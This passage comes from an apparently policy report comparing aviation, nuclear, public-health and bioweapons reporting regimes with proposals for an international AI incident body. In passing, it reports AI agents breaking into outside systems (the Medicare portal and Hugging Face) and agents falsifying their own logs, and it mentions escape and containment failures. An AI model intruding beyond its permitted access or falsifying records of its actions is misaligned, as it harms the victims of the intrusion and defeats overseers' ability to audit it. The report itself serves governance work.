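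2. **Participation.** Each of those countries may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. They may examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, attend the read-out of the recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must supply what they know and may not disclose findings without permission.
3. **Comments.** Participating countries receive the draft report and usually have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for longer. The investigating country must either take in the substance of a comment or, if its author wishes, attach it to the report.
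4. **Publication.** The final report should appear within 12 months if possible. If it does not, the investigating country owes the public an interim statement on each anniversary.

A country whose only connection to the accident is the death of its citizens has fewer rights. It may send an expert to visit the site, follow the inquiry's progress and receive the final report, but that expert has no right to the unpublished evidence.

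One aviation rule fits the Medicare breach well. If a serious incident happens in a country that does not know about it, the country where the aircraft is registered or the operator's country must tell the country where it happened. No equivalent rule required the United States to tell Australia about OpenAI's agent.

Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' opinions for purposes other than accident investigation. A designated national authority can lift the restriction if it decides that disclosure matters more than the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones. Witnesses therefore have strong but not absolute protection, and a government that wants a prosecution may weigh disclosure against that damage differently than an investigator would.

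### When the investigating state owns the airline

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia had the right to lead the investigation, but its government owned the airline. The United States took part because the aircraft was designed and built there, and it also had a stake in the findings because Boeing is an American company. To limit American influence, Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to Paris for analysis by the French accident investigators, the BEA, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

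Ethiopia published its final report on 23 December 2022, 45 months after the crash, and blamed only Boeing. According to Africanews (2022), the head of the inquiry said the company had failed to "disclose early and attentively" the problems with its MCAS software. MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the BEA agreed that MCAS played a major part. The dispute was about why the sensor failed and what else went wrong. Ethiopia attributed the false reading to electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB (2023) found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane and torn it off, and said that Ethiopia's report left out the evidence for this. Both agencies also wanted a fuller account of the crew's actions and the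 airline's training.

Annex 13 entitled the American NTSB and the French BEA to have their comments attached to Ethiopia's final accident report. According to the NTSB (2022), Ethiopia instead linked to an outdated version of the American comments and had significantly changed the report since the last draft the Americans saw. The BEA (2023) complained that its comments were not directly appended either. Each agency then published its own comments.

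The foreign agencies have the better case on the sensor. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so the BEA had no obvious motive to excuse Boeing. The Ethiopian investigators also never searched the taxiway for bird remains, according to the NTSB. The American position on MCAS is less convincing. The NTSB called it misleading to say that crews lacked documentation, because Boeing had sent information to airlines four months earlier, but AviationPros writes that those instructions "later proved distressingly inadequate". Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died in the crash, feared that talk of birds and pilots would distract from a design that let one failed sensor bring down an aircraft.

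Annex 13 could not make Ethiopia impartial or force it to print an objection. But other countries had taken part in the investigation from the start, so they knew enough to object in detail, and readers can now compare their accounts with Ethiopia's instead of relying on Ethiopia's alone.

In March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed and killed all 132 people on board. The airline is state-owned, and China had still not released a final report more than four years later. It cited national security, according to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026). The US National Transportation Safety Board had taken part in the investigation because the aircraft and engines were American. On 1 May 2026, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported, the board responded to a public records request by releasing flight recorder data indicating that somebody had cut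 off the fuel to both engines. The cockpit voice recording might show who did it, but only China can release that recording.

The release put a second copy of the evidence to good use. But Annex 13 forbids a state holding such data to disclose it without the investigating state's consent, while American law lets the NTSB publish records of a foreign inquiry after two years. A government that expects American law to prevail may therefore hesitate to send its next flight recorder to Washington.

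Accident reports in aviation are often late or missing. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026), written for the airlines' trade association IATA, found that states completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with Annex 13. A paper for the ICAO Assembly counted 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023, of which 57% had final reports. Flight Safety Foundation figures, carried by Airways, show that 58% of airline accidents in 2020–2024 led to a final report, but only 41% of fatal accidents did. The three counts cover different accidents and periods, but all show a large share of reports missing despite a binding duty to report and a deadline.

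Searle suspects that many states have lost the capacity to investigate because accidents have become so rare. That is plausible, but it would not explain China's silence, since China has plenty of investigators. In March 2026 ICAO adopted changes to address conflicts of interest. A state whose impartiality is in doubt may delegate the inquiry to another state or a regional organisation, or invite ICAO and other countries to observe. These options apply from November 2028, and the state with the conflict still decides whether to use them.

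### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off as workers arrived at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, then worked out from the wind and the mix of radioactive particles that the source lay to the east. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked for information and got no useful answer. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

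Governments then moved unusually fast. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, and it took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Four of them are international organisations.

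The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in an amount that could matter for safety in another country. The state must notify the IAEA and, directly or through it, the countries at risk, giving the time, place and nature of the accident and the data needed to assess it. This trigger suits an early warning because it applies even if no one has fallen ill. But the treaty sets no numerical threshold for the radiation released, so the state with the accident is the first to judge whether the amount could matter.

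Accidents on that scale are rare, so the Convention has had few real tests. Japan reported to the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. But when the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea three weeks later, South Korea complained that nobody had warned it.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. No country reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak complex reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report. The case shows that a release is hard to hide, but that a state can deny one with little consequence. Other countries got no explanation of what had gone wrong and could not check whether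 it might happen again.

The Convention covers reactors wherever they are, including military ones, but lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. For less serious failures, the IAEA has separate reporting systems for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities, as Wei and Heim note, so engineers can learn from a faulty valve without any government declaring an emergency.

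### Four questions and 24 hours

Public health has the most practical test for when to tell other countries. Governments agreed the present International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to disclose the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, which was no help with a new disease. Now a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must ask:

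1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza without applying the questions, and Gomez and colleagues used this list as their model for the AI incidents that should be escalated directly. An official can answer the first three questions without waiting for a death toll. The fourth is more awkward because the government has to predict how others will punish it for reporting.

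WHO may act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government concerned to report. It must first ask that government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share its information with other governments. Countries must also tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a danger abroad.

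WHO used these powers at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and a message on a disease-alert network, and the next day they asked China for information. China replied on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. Because WHO can use unofficial reports, it got an answer within days, but it could not make China give a complete one. WHO cannot send inspectors into a country uninvited or impose fines. Governments grade their own preparedness every year, and outside evaluations are voluntary. Between 2009 and 2024 WHO declared eight international health emergencies under the Regulations.

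The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered its withdrawal. In July 2025 his administration also rejected amendments to the Regulations that other states had agreed in 2024 and that came into force in September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The administration objected that they would give WHO influence over American health policy, although they give it no power to order lockdowns or any other domestic measure. Leaving WHO probably ended American duties under the older text too, because non-members have to opt in, so WHO would learn of an outbreak in the United States only if the government chose to report it or someone else did.

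Despite the withdrawal, the United States remains in ICAO and is a party to the nuclear convention, so it is not refusing to report in general. It clearly benefits from the aviation system, because when American aircraft crash abroad, Annex 13 gives American investigators access to the wreckage.

### When reporting hurts the reporter

Indonesia had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country in the mid-2000s, and it sent virus samples to WHO's network of laboratories. Then its officials learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. They expected that the country would be unable to afford or obtain such a vaccine in a pandemic. Indonesia stopped sending samples around the start of 2007, and its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, said the country had a sovereign right to its viruses.

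Withholding the virus put everyone at risk, because vaccine makers need current strains. But Indonesia's complaint was fair, since it was supplying the raw material for products that would go first to richer countries. The Regulations required Indonesia to report human cases but did not clearly require it to share virus samples, so it could keep doing the first without the second.

WHO's members settled the quarrel with an agreement in 2011. Countries share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that use WHO's network contribute money each year and agree to set aside vaccines or other benefits for a pandemic. The agreement took four years to negotiate and covers only influenza. In AI, the equivalent of a virus sample would be a transcript or a working attack, which a developer elsewhere could use to improve its own product. Countries that supply such material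 will want something in return, perhaps the resulting safeguards or early access to tests.

South Africa's experience in November 2021 was harsher, since it had shared its findings promptly. Scientists there and in Botswana identified a heavily mutated coronavirus, which South Africa reported to WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in the region from 29 November. WHO had advised against such bans. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before the bans began. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its advanced sequencing.

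The governments had a reason to impose the bans, since nobody yet knew how dangerous the variant was and a few days' delay might have helped hospitals prepare. But the restrictions fell on the countries that had looked for the variant, not on those with poor laboratories. Under the Regulations, such measures should rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than necessary, but a state that ignores this faces no penalty.

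An AI developer that tests its models hard could be treated the same way. If foreign governments stopped buying from whichever company reported the most escapes, it would make commercial sense to run fewer tests. The body that receives a report can promise not to punish the sender, but it has much less control over what customers and other governments do after reading the report.

### Declarations that half the members send

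Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since 1986 to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, past weapons programmes and unusual outbreaks. The treaty has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a verification system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared the system would expose secrets of its companies and defence research.

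A little over 100 of the nearly 190 members have sent a declaration in recent years, up from less than half before about 2021. A state that sends nothing suffers no consequence and can still read the others' declarations, which encourages free-riding. The forms also take work, which brings no visible benefit to a small country with no relevant laboratories.

A state's participation in a reporting system is weak evidence that its reports are honest. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention from the start of the declaration system, but for years they disclosed nothing about its biological weapons programme, the largest in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992 that the programme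 had existed.

The American aviation system is also voluntary, and it receives a hundred thousand reports a year. The system protects reporters, an analyst reads every report, and some reporters can see a runway marking changed as a result. Those who submit declarations about biological laboratories get none of these benefits.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. This works because the wreckage is there, so everyone else needs that country's cooperation and has a reason to offer something in return. In AI incidents, the country where the harm occurs doesn't have the evidence. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the harm was in Australia, but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had done. If a rule had given Australia only the lead, it would have had to run the inquiry without that record.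 A right to take part and see everything relevant would be worth more to Australia, but only if the United States could require OpenAI to open its files.

States can promise that airlines will cooperate with accident investigations because they license the airlines. An airline that hid its flight recorders would soon lose its permission to fly. Reactors also need licences, and governments run most of the important disease laboratories. A few private companies build frontier models, and the United States does not require a licence to do so. A government could in good faith sign an AI version of Annex 13, the international standards for investigating air accidents, and still be unable to make companies hand over their logs.

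Outsiders are also less likely to discover an AI incident. Sweden detected Chernobyl in about two days without Moscow's help, and any competent laboratory can sequence a virus once it has a sample. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. An agent's intrusion leaves traces in the victim's records, which Hugging Face used well. But those traces look much like a human hacker's, and an escape that stays inside the developer's own network leaves none outside it. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because a laboratory looks much the same from outside whatever happens in it, and self-declaration has a worse record there than in any other system covered here.

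Aviation partly solved the problem of missing traces by requiring aircraft to carry recorders. Requiring tamper-resistant logs of AI agents' actions would help in a similar way, especially since the agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified some of their logs. A developer could also lodge a copy of its logs with a second custodian at little cost, whereas a flight recorder cannot be divided between two countries. The China Eastern case shows the value of having evidence that no single government controls.

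Of the differences between AI and these fields, secrecy is the hardest to deal with. A rival manufacturer learns little from an airliner accident report that it could not learn by buying the aircraft. A full report on the Hugging Face attack describes how well an unreleased model can break into computers, which interests both competitors and armies. Civil aviation rules exclude military aircraft, and the nuclear convention lets each state decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Civilian and military uses of AI cannot be separated as cleanly, because the same model may write a company's software and probe an adversary's network. China has cited national security to withhold a report on a passenger jet, and governments will find it far easier to make that claim about a frontier model.

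When Ethiopia finished its report after 45 months, the 737 MAX was still in service around the world. AI developers replace their models within months, so even a report that met the 12-month target might describe a system that nobody used any more. Annex 13 lets investigators issue urgent recommendations at any stage and encourages a public preliminary report within 30 days after prominent accidents. An AI body would have to rely on such early recommendations and preliminary reports far more than on the final report.

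The comparison with aviation is encouraging in two respects. ICAO depends on 193 governments with very uneven skills, whereas a handful of developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models. When a developer finds a fault, it can often correct every copy it hosts simultaneously, while airlines must repair aircraft one by one.

The immunity that pilots get would need adapting for AI. Pilots report to NASA partly to avoid having the FAA suspend their licence. An engineer at an AI company has no such licence and fears dismissal more than a regulator, so protection would have to come from employment law.

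Some rules would carry over to AI with little change because they do not depend on physical evidence such as wreckage. One is the duty to tell a country about an incident it has not noticed. Another is WHO's right to take an unofficial report to the government concerned and expect an answer within 24 hours. A body with that right could ask about an AI incident reported by a victim or a researcher, but not about one that nobody has noticed yet, as with Medicare before August.

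## Proposals for a multilateral body, and whether all parties would join

No international body can yet require a government or a developer to answer questions about an AI incident. In autumn 2026, scientists and heads of government made several proposals that could change this. The proposals use similar terms, such as "standards" and "reporting", but the bodies they describe would have very different powers, so a country that would readily join one might refuse another.

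### Five kinds of body

| Kind of body | Members | Who reports | What it may demand | Who pays | What protects its impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | None needed | Anyone, or nobody if staff collect news reports | Nothing | A host organisation or donors | Published rules for entries; a right of reply |
| Confidential clearing house | Developers, governments and likely victims | Members | Follow-up answers, if members have agreed to give them | Members' fees | Staff whom no single member can appoint or dismiss |
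| Standards board | Governments and their regulators | Governments | Explanations from governments; nothing from companies | Members or a host organisation | Decisions by consensus; reviews by other members |
| Accident investigator | States that host developers and states where harm occurs | Developers and affected states | Logs, interviews and access to models, under national laws | Fixed dues from states | Teams from several countries; published dissents |
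| Inspectorate | States that ratify a treaty | States, on a fixed schedule | Entry to sites, records and tests of models | Fixed dues from states | Career staff; the same inspection rules for every member |

Anyone can start a register, because it needs no treaty or permission. A clearing house depends much more on trust, because its staff read confidential reports and pass on warnings. Senders may be reluctant to share reports if a member government might prosecute them. One solution is to send governments the warnings without the underlying reports.

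A standards board leaves enforcement to its members' own laws. An investigator needs stronger rights, but only after a serious incident. Annex 13 leaves air accident investigations to states, so no world body conducts them. An AI investigator could likewise be a small office that assembles a team from several countries for each case. Its funding would matter a great deal. The METR and Redwood staff worked unpaid for six days, but few people could do that for an inquiry lasting months. If the developer paid the investigator for each case, the investigator would have a reason to please it.

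Inspectors could check whether a developer had left anything out of its reports without waiting for an incident. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests in a year, five of which involve reportable incidents, and reports none of them. An inspector who read the logs of 100 randomly chosen tests would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. Reading the logs of 56 tests would give about a 25% chance, the point at which the developer in the earlier numerical example no longer gained by staying silent. These figures assume that the logs are complete and that the inspector recognises an incident when reading about one, and either assumption could be wrong.

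One organisation can run both a register and a clearing house, as NASA does with pilots' reports, which it publishes without names. Adding an inspectorate would be harder, because members may be reluctant to send frank reports to the body that inspects them.

### What the existing registers record

The two best-known registers of AI incidents start from published reports. The OECD launched its AI incident monitor in 2023. Its software scans news articles, picks out those that seem to describe an incident or a hazard, groups articles about the same event and writes a summary. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

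Automatic sorting produces some odd entries. OECD's *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation* (2025) covers a warning that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, not something an AI system had done. The automatic explanation for including it is that the harms could plausibly arise, which is also the test for a real near miss. A researcher counting hazards therefore has to remove the entries about people's opinions first.

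The AI Incident Database relies on human editors rather than software. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, launched it in 2020, and another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a link to a published report. Editors decide whether the event qualifies, then either give it a new incident number or add the report to an existing incident. The database has more than a thousand incidents. Editors can reject a story that is only a warning, but they are slower than software and can handle fewer stories.

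News reports are a good source on harm that happens in public. A faked video of a politician or a chatbot's dangerous advice to a customer has witnesses, and journalists may find victims whom the developer never hears from. A register can also collect news reports for almost nothing and without the developer's cooperation. But a model's failed escape attempt inside a company's own network has no outside witnesses, and incidents in places with few reporters are less likely to reach either register. News articles seldom include the model's version or safeguard settings, so an analyst can rarely tell whether two similar incidents had the same cause.

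Press counts also depend on how much attention incidents get, not just how many happen. If 100 incidents happen every month and journalists report 20 of them, the register shows 20. If an alarming case then leads journalists to report 35, the register shows a 75% rise even though the number of incidents has not changed. To tell whether incidents are rising or only coverage is, a monitor would need a second source that does not depend on the news, such as reports that developers must file by law.

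The OECD's common reporting framework could supply the form for those reports. Its 29 criteria cover topics such as the basic facts of the incident, the harm and the people affected, the industry, the data, the model and the task it was performing, but governments do not have to use them. China is not among the OECD's 38 member countries, so it may prefer a form adopted by the United Nations.

### From the first proposals to the October letter

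Proposals for an international AI body predate the incidents of 2026. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2024, a UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel, which later studied the Hugging Face case, but decided not to recommend an agency yet. Fortune (2024) reported that, in the same month, a group of scientists proposed that each country set up an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would cooperate, and a new international body would follow in the long term.

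Two years later, in an open letter of 13 October 2026, scientists called for the immediate creation of an international body that would standardise ways of containing AI models and record every containment failure. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both did pioneering work on neural networks. The signatories want reporting to be compulsory and the reports to be made public eventually. They also want developers, by default, to keep models that are capable of cyberattacks physically or logically cut off from outside networks until the body has agreed on safer methods.

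David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people who work in AI and in security. Those consultations may explain the letter's narrow focus on containment. An agent using permitted internet access, as in the British tests, may harm a stranger without any containment failure. The register would also exclude most misuse, because a criminal who uses an AI agent does not need it to escape.

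The signatories leave most of the design open, including which states would belong, who would pay and how the body would obtain a report that a company refused to send. They want the reports to serve both learning and accountability, which Wei and Heim found usually require opposite designs. The word "eventually" allows a compromise. The body could keep a report confidential until the developer has fixed the weakness and warned the victims, then publish it after a fixed period even if the developer objects.

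### The statement by twenty countries

Norway and Finland started *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a declaration that leaders issued on 21 September, the day the UN panel published its brief. It has 22 signatures, but two are from Finland and one is from the president of the European Commission, so it represents 20 countries, fewer than some news reports suggested. The signatory countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

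The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

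The leaders mention incident reports only in the request to governments and regional organisations, not among the institution's jobs. The institution would bring states together in response to a new level of capability rather than an incident. A government could therefore support the whole text while sharing its incident reports only with a few allies. The leaders also do not define "serious" or set the thresholds.

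According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspectors. The written statement is much less ambitious, which probably helped to attract signatures. Even so, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories at the launch, according to *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Other countries can still sign.

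### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with international organisations such as the IMF. The United States and China both belong to it.

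The Financial Stability Board works in four steps:

1. Members pool what they know about weaknesses in the financial system, some of it confidential.
2. They agree by consensus on a standard or a recommendation.
3. Each government decides how to put it into national law.
4. Members review one another's progress, and the board publishes the results.

The board's charter creates no legal obligations, and the board cannot inspect banks, fine them or stop them selling a product. The Bank for International Settlements houses its small secretariat in Basel and pays most of the secretariat's costs. Members follow the board's advice mainly because other governments and investors notice when they do not. This pressure often works. For example, the board lists each year the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. But the United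 States, the EU and Britain all missed the agreed January 2023 date for the last part of the Basel III bank capital rules, which a sister committee had written.

The Financial Stability Board has already handled a problem similar to the one in AI. Banks that operate in several countries had to report the same cyberattack to different regulators on different forms. In April 2025 the board published a common format for these reports, which each country may adopt while keeping its own thresholds and deadlines. An AI board could do the same with the OECD's criteria without any government having to give up authority.

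Canadian ministers have described a body much stronger than the Financial Stability Board, which does not test or approve financial products. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that the new board would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). According to BetaKit, it would regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. If Canada follows the Financial Stability Board's design, countries that dislike regulation could join, but the board could not block a dangerous release. Giving the board that power would mean the comparison with finance no longer helps to persuade those countries.

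Solomon raised the idea with G7 and G20 governments in September. By 3 December Solomon was calling it urgent, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. But when reporters asked whether the board would definitely be set up, the minister said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026).

### Britain's Manchester Compact

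Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

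Burnham has not said who would receive the incident reports. The compact could become a standards board, a clearing house or only a joint promise. The UK AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, and these may show which of the three Britain intends. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would give them some technical help before any compact exists.

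Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27–28 November 2027. That timetable is slow for such an urgent warning, since developers will have replaced their current models several times by then.

### The case for universal membership

Supporters of a body to which all countries report rely on five claims:

1. AI incidents cross borders.
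2. Every state gains from other states' reports.
3. The body can protect secrets.
4. The body can be impartial.
5. The leading AI powers will accept it.

Few people dispute that some incidents cross borders. The breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare did, and misuse can too. Within about a week in late 2026, Britain and Canada both disclosed attacks on government systems that they believe involved AI tools. Neither has named a culprit. British and Canadian officials can compare their evidence directly, but a third country that found the same traces in its records might not know whom to ask. A shared body would give that country somewhere to send its evidence.

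A more serious doubt is whether a problem that crosses borders needs an international remedy. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the Hugging Face breach on the company's management, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign their letter, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures (CNA). If they are right, American regulators could fix the problem at its source and everyone else would benefit, but only if the United States made and enforced the necessary rules. LeCun's diagnosis also gives engineers a good reason to want a register, since they learn a lot from other people's failures.

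Some states would gain much more than others from sharing reports. The United States would supply far more information about frontier models than it received, at least at first, while a country without a developer would receive warnings and have little to send. The imbalance is smaller for models whose weights are public. The developer has no logs of copies that people run on their own computers, so the evidence of an incident may be in any country where someone used one. American agencies, for example, would have a clear interest in reports from abroad about Chinese open models.

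Secrets become harder to keep as membership grows. If every member sees every report and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two members, 18% with twenty and 86% with 193, the UN's current membership. The real figures would differ, and some members would be adversaries who wanted the secrets for themselves. A universal body therefore can't let every member see every report. Its staff could read the evidence and send members only what they need to protect themselves, but states would then have to trust the staff.

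That trust depends on impartiality, which requires more than honest staff. Impartial people may still reach a one-sided conclusion if their evidence is one-sided, a risk the UN's scientific panel took when it relied largely on the companies' own disclosures. Staff may also have conflicts of interest, since most people who know frontier models in detail have worked for the companies that build them. The body could require its staff to declare past employers and shares, keep them off cases that involve either, and accept evidence from victims as well as developers.

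Member states can bias a body too, especially when they choose which incidents it examines. If members voted on this, a majority could have the body investigate American companies and ignore Chinese ones, or the reverse. Under a consensus rule, any state could protect its own companies by objecting. A fixed trigger would be fairer. For instance, the staff would open a case whenever an AI agent had entered a system in another country. The accused state or company could attach its reply to the findings.

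### What the leading powers would accept

The claim that the leading powers will accept such a body is the weakest of the five. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that the United States totally rejected global AI governance. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Kratsios repeated this at the Security Council the next day and argued that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

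Kratsios appeals mainly to democratic accountability, saying that Americans' elected representatives should make the rules for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people. This is a strong objection to an inspectorate, whose staff no voter could remove, but a much weaker one to a clearing house, which makes no rules. Relying on national rules also leaves a gap, because Australia's parliament can regulate what OpenAI sells in Australia but can do little about how the company runs its tests in California. And if every government wrote its own reporting law, a developer whose agents had reached twenty countries might have to file twenty different reports.

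Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States supports international dialogue on new technologies, but that it must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The White House might therefore accept a body that only exchanged warnings. Because it is wary of such drift, the founding text would have to limit what the body could do, and a promise to keep the body small would not be enough.

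American companies are more willing than their government. At the same Security Council meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, accurate systems to report and classify AI incidents, and for secure channels to share information about new threats with governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. These speeches are not binding, but they make it harder for the companies to argue later that reporting is impractical.

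China has expressed more support for international oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. Xinhua reported on 23 September that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and called for better emergency response and cooperation across borders. Fu also attacked exclusive "small circles" of countries, which suggests that Beijing might object to a board that began with the G7.

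China's support is untested, because while the United States refuses, China can endorse a UN body without sharing any logs. It would probably guard DeepSeek's records at least as closely as it has guarded its findings on the China Eastern crash. Fu's statement also included every country's right to choose its own AI technology, which a government could use to resist common safety standards.

China is also building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. China's foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation focuses on practical cooperation and building skills in developing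 countries, according to a Xinhua report of 9 November. This work differs from collecting evidence about incidents, but the organisation could add an incident register later, which might leave the world with two incomplete registers.

The EU's position is less clear. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported. Yet the Commission's president had signed the September statement, and Virkkunen had called for close international coordination at a G20 meeting earlier that month (InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026)). Even if the Act is sufficient for the EU, it does not guarantee that countries such as Kenya or Australia will learn what the EU knows. The EU would give up little by sharing short warnings, provided that it respected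 the Act's protection of trade secrets.

Smaller states have the most to gain from a universal body, because few developers or large powers need anything from them in a direct exchange. They also want more than warnings. Signatories of the September statement asked that countries in all regions have access to scientific skills and trusted evaluation, and cautioned against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. A body that offered help after an attack, as well as training, would attract more members than one that only asked for reports. Some governments are keeping their options open. Kazakhstan, for example, signed both the September statement and the Shanghai agreement.

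### What to expect from the G20 in Miami

The leaders' summit is due on 14–15 December 2026 in Doral, near Miami, so it had produced no decisions as of 5 December. The main AI text for the leaders to consider is the non-binding Carolina Principles, which ministers endorsed in early September. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the principles call on countries to make rules sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. All the participating countries, including China and Russia, agreed to them.

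Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, all G20 members, backed an international institution less than three weeks later. The two positions are compatible if the institution does not regulate anyone, or if the principles concern only regulators within countries. A register or a clearing house would fit the principles fairly easily, but Canada's board would not if it decided which models a company could release. Adopting the principles in Miami would therefore give opponents of a strong body a text to quote to Britain in 2027, without ruling out a weak body.

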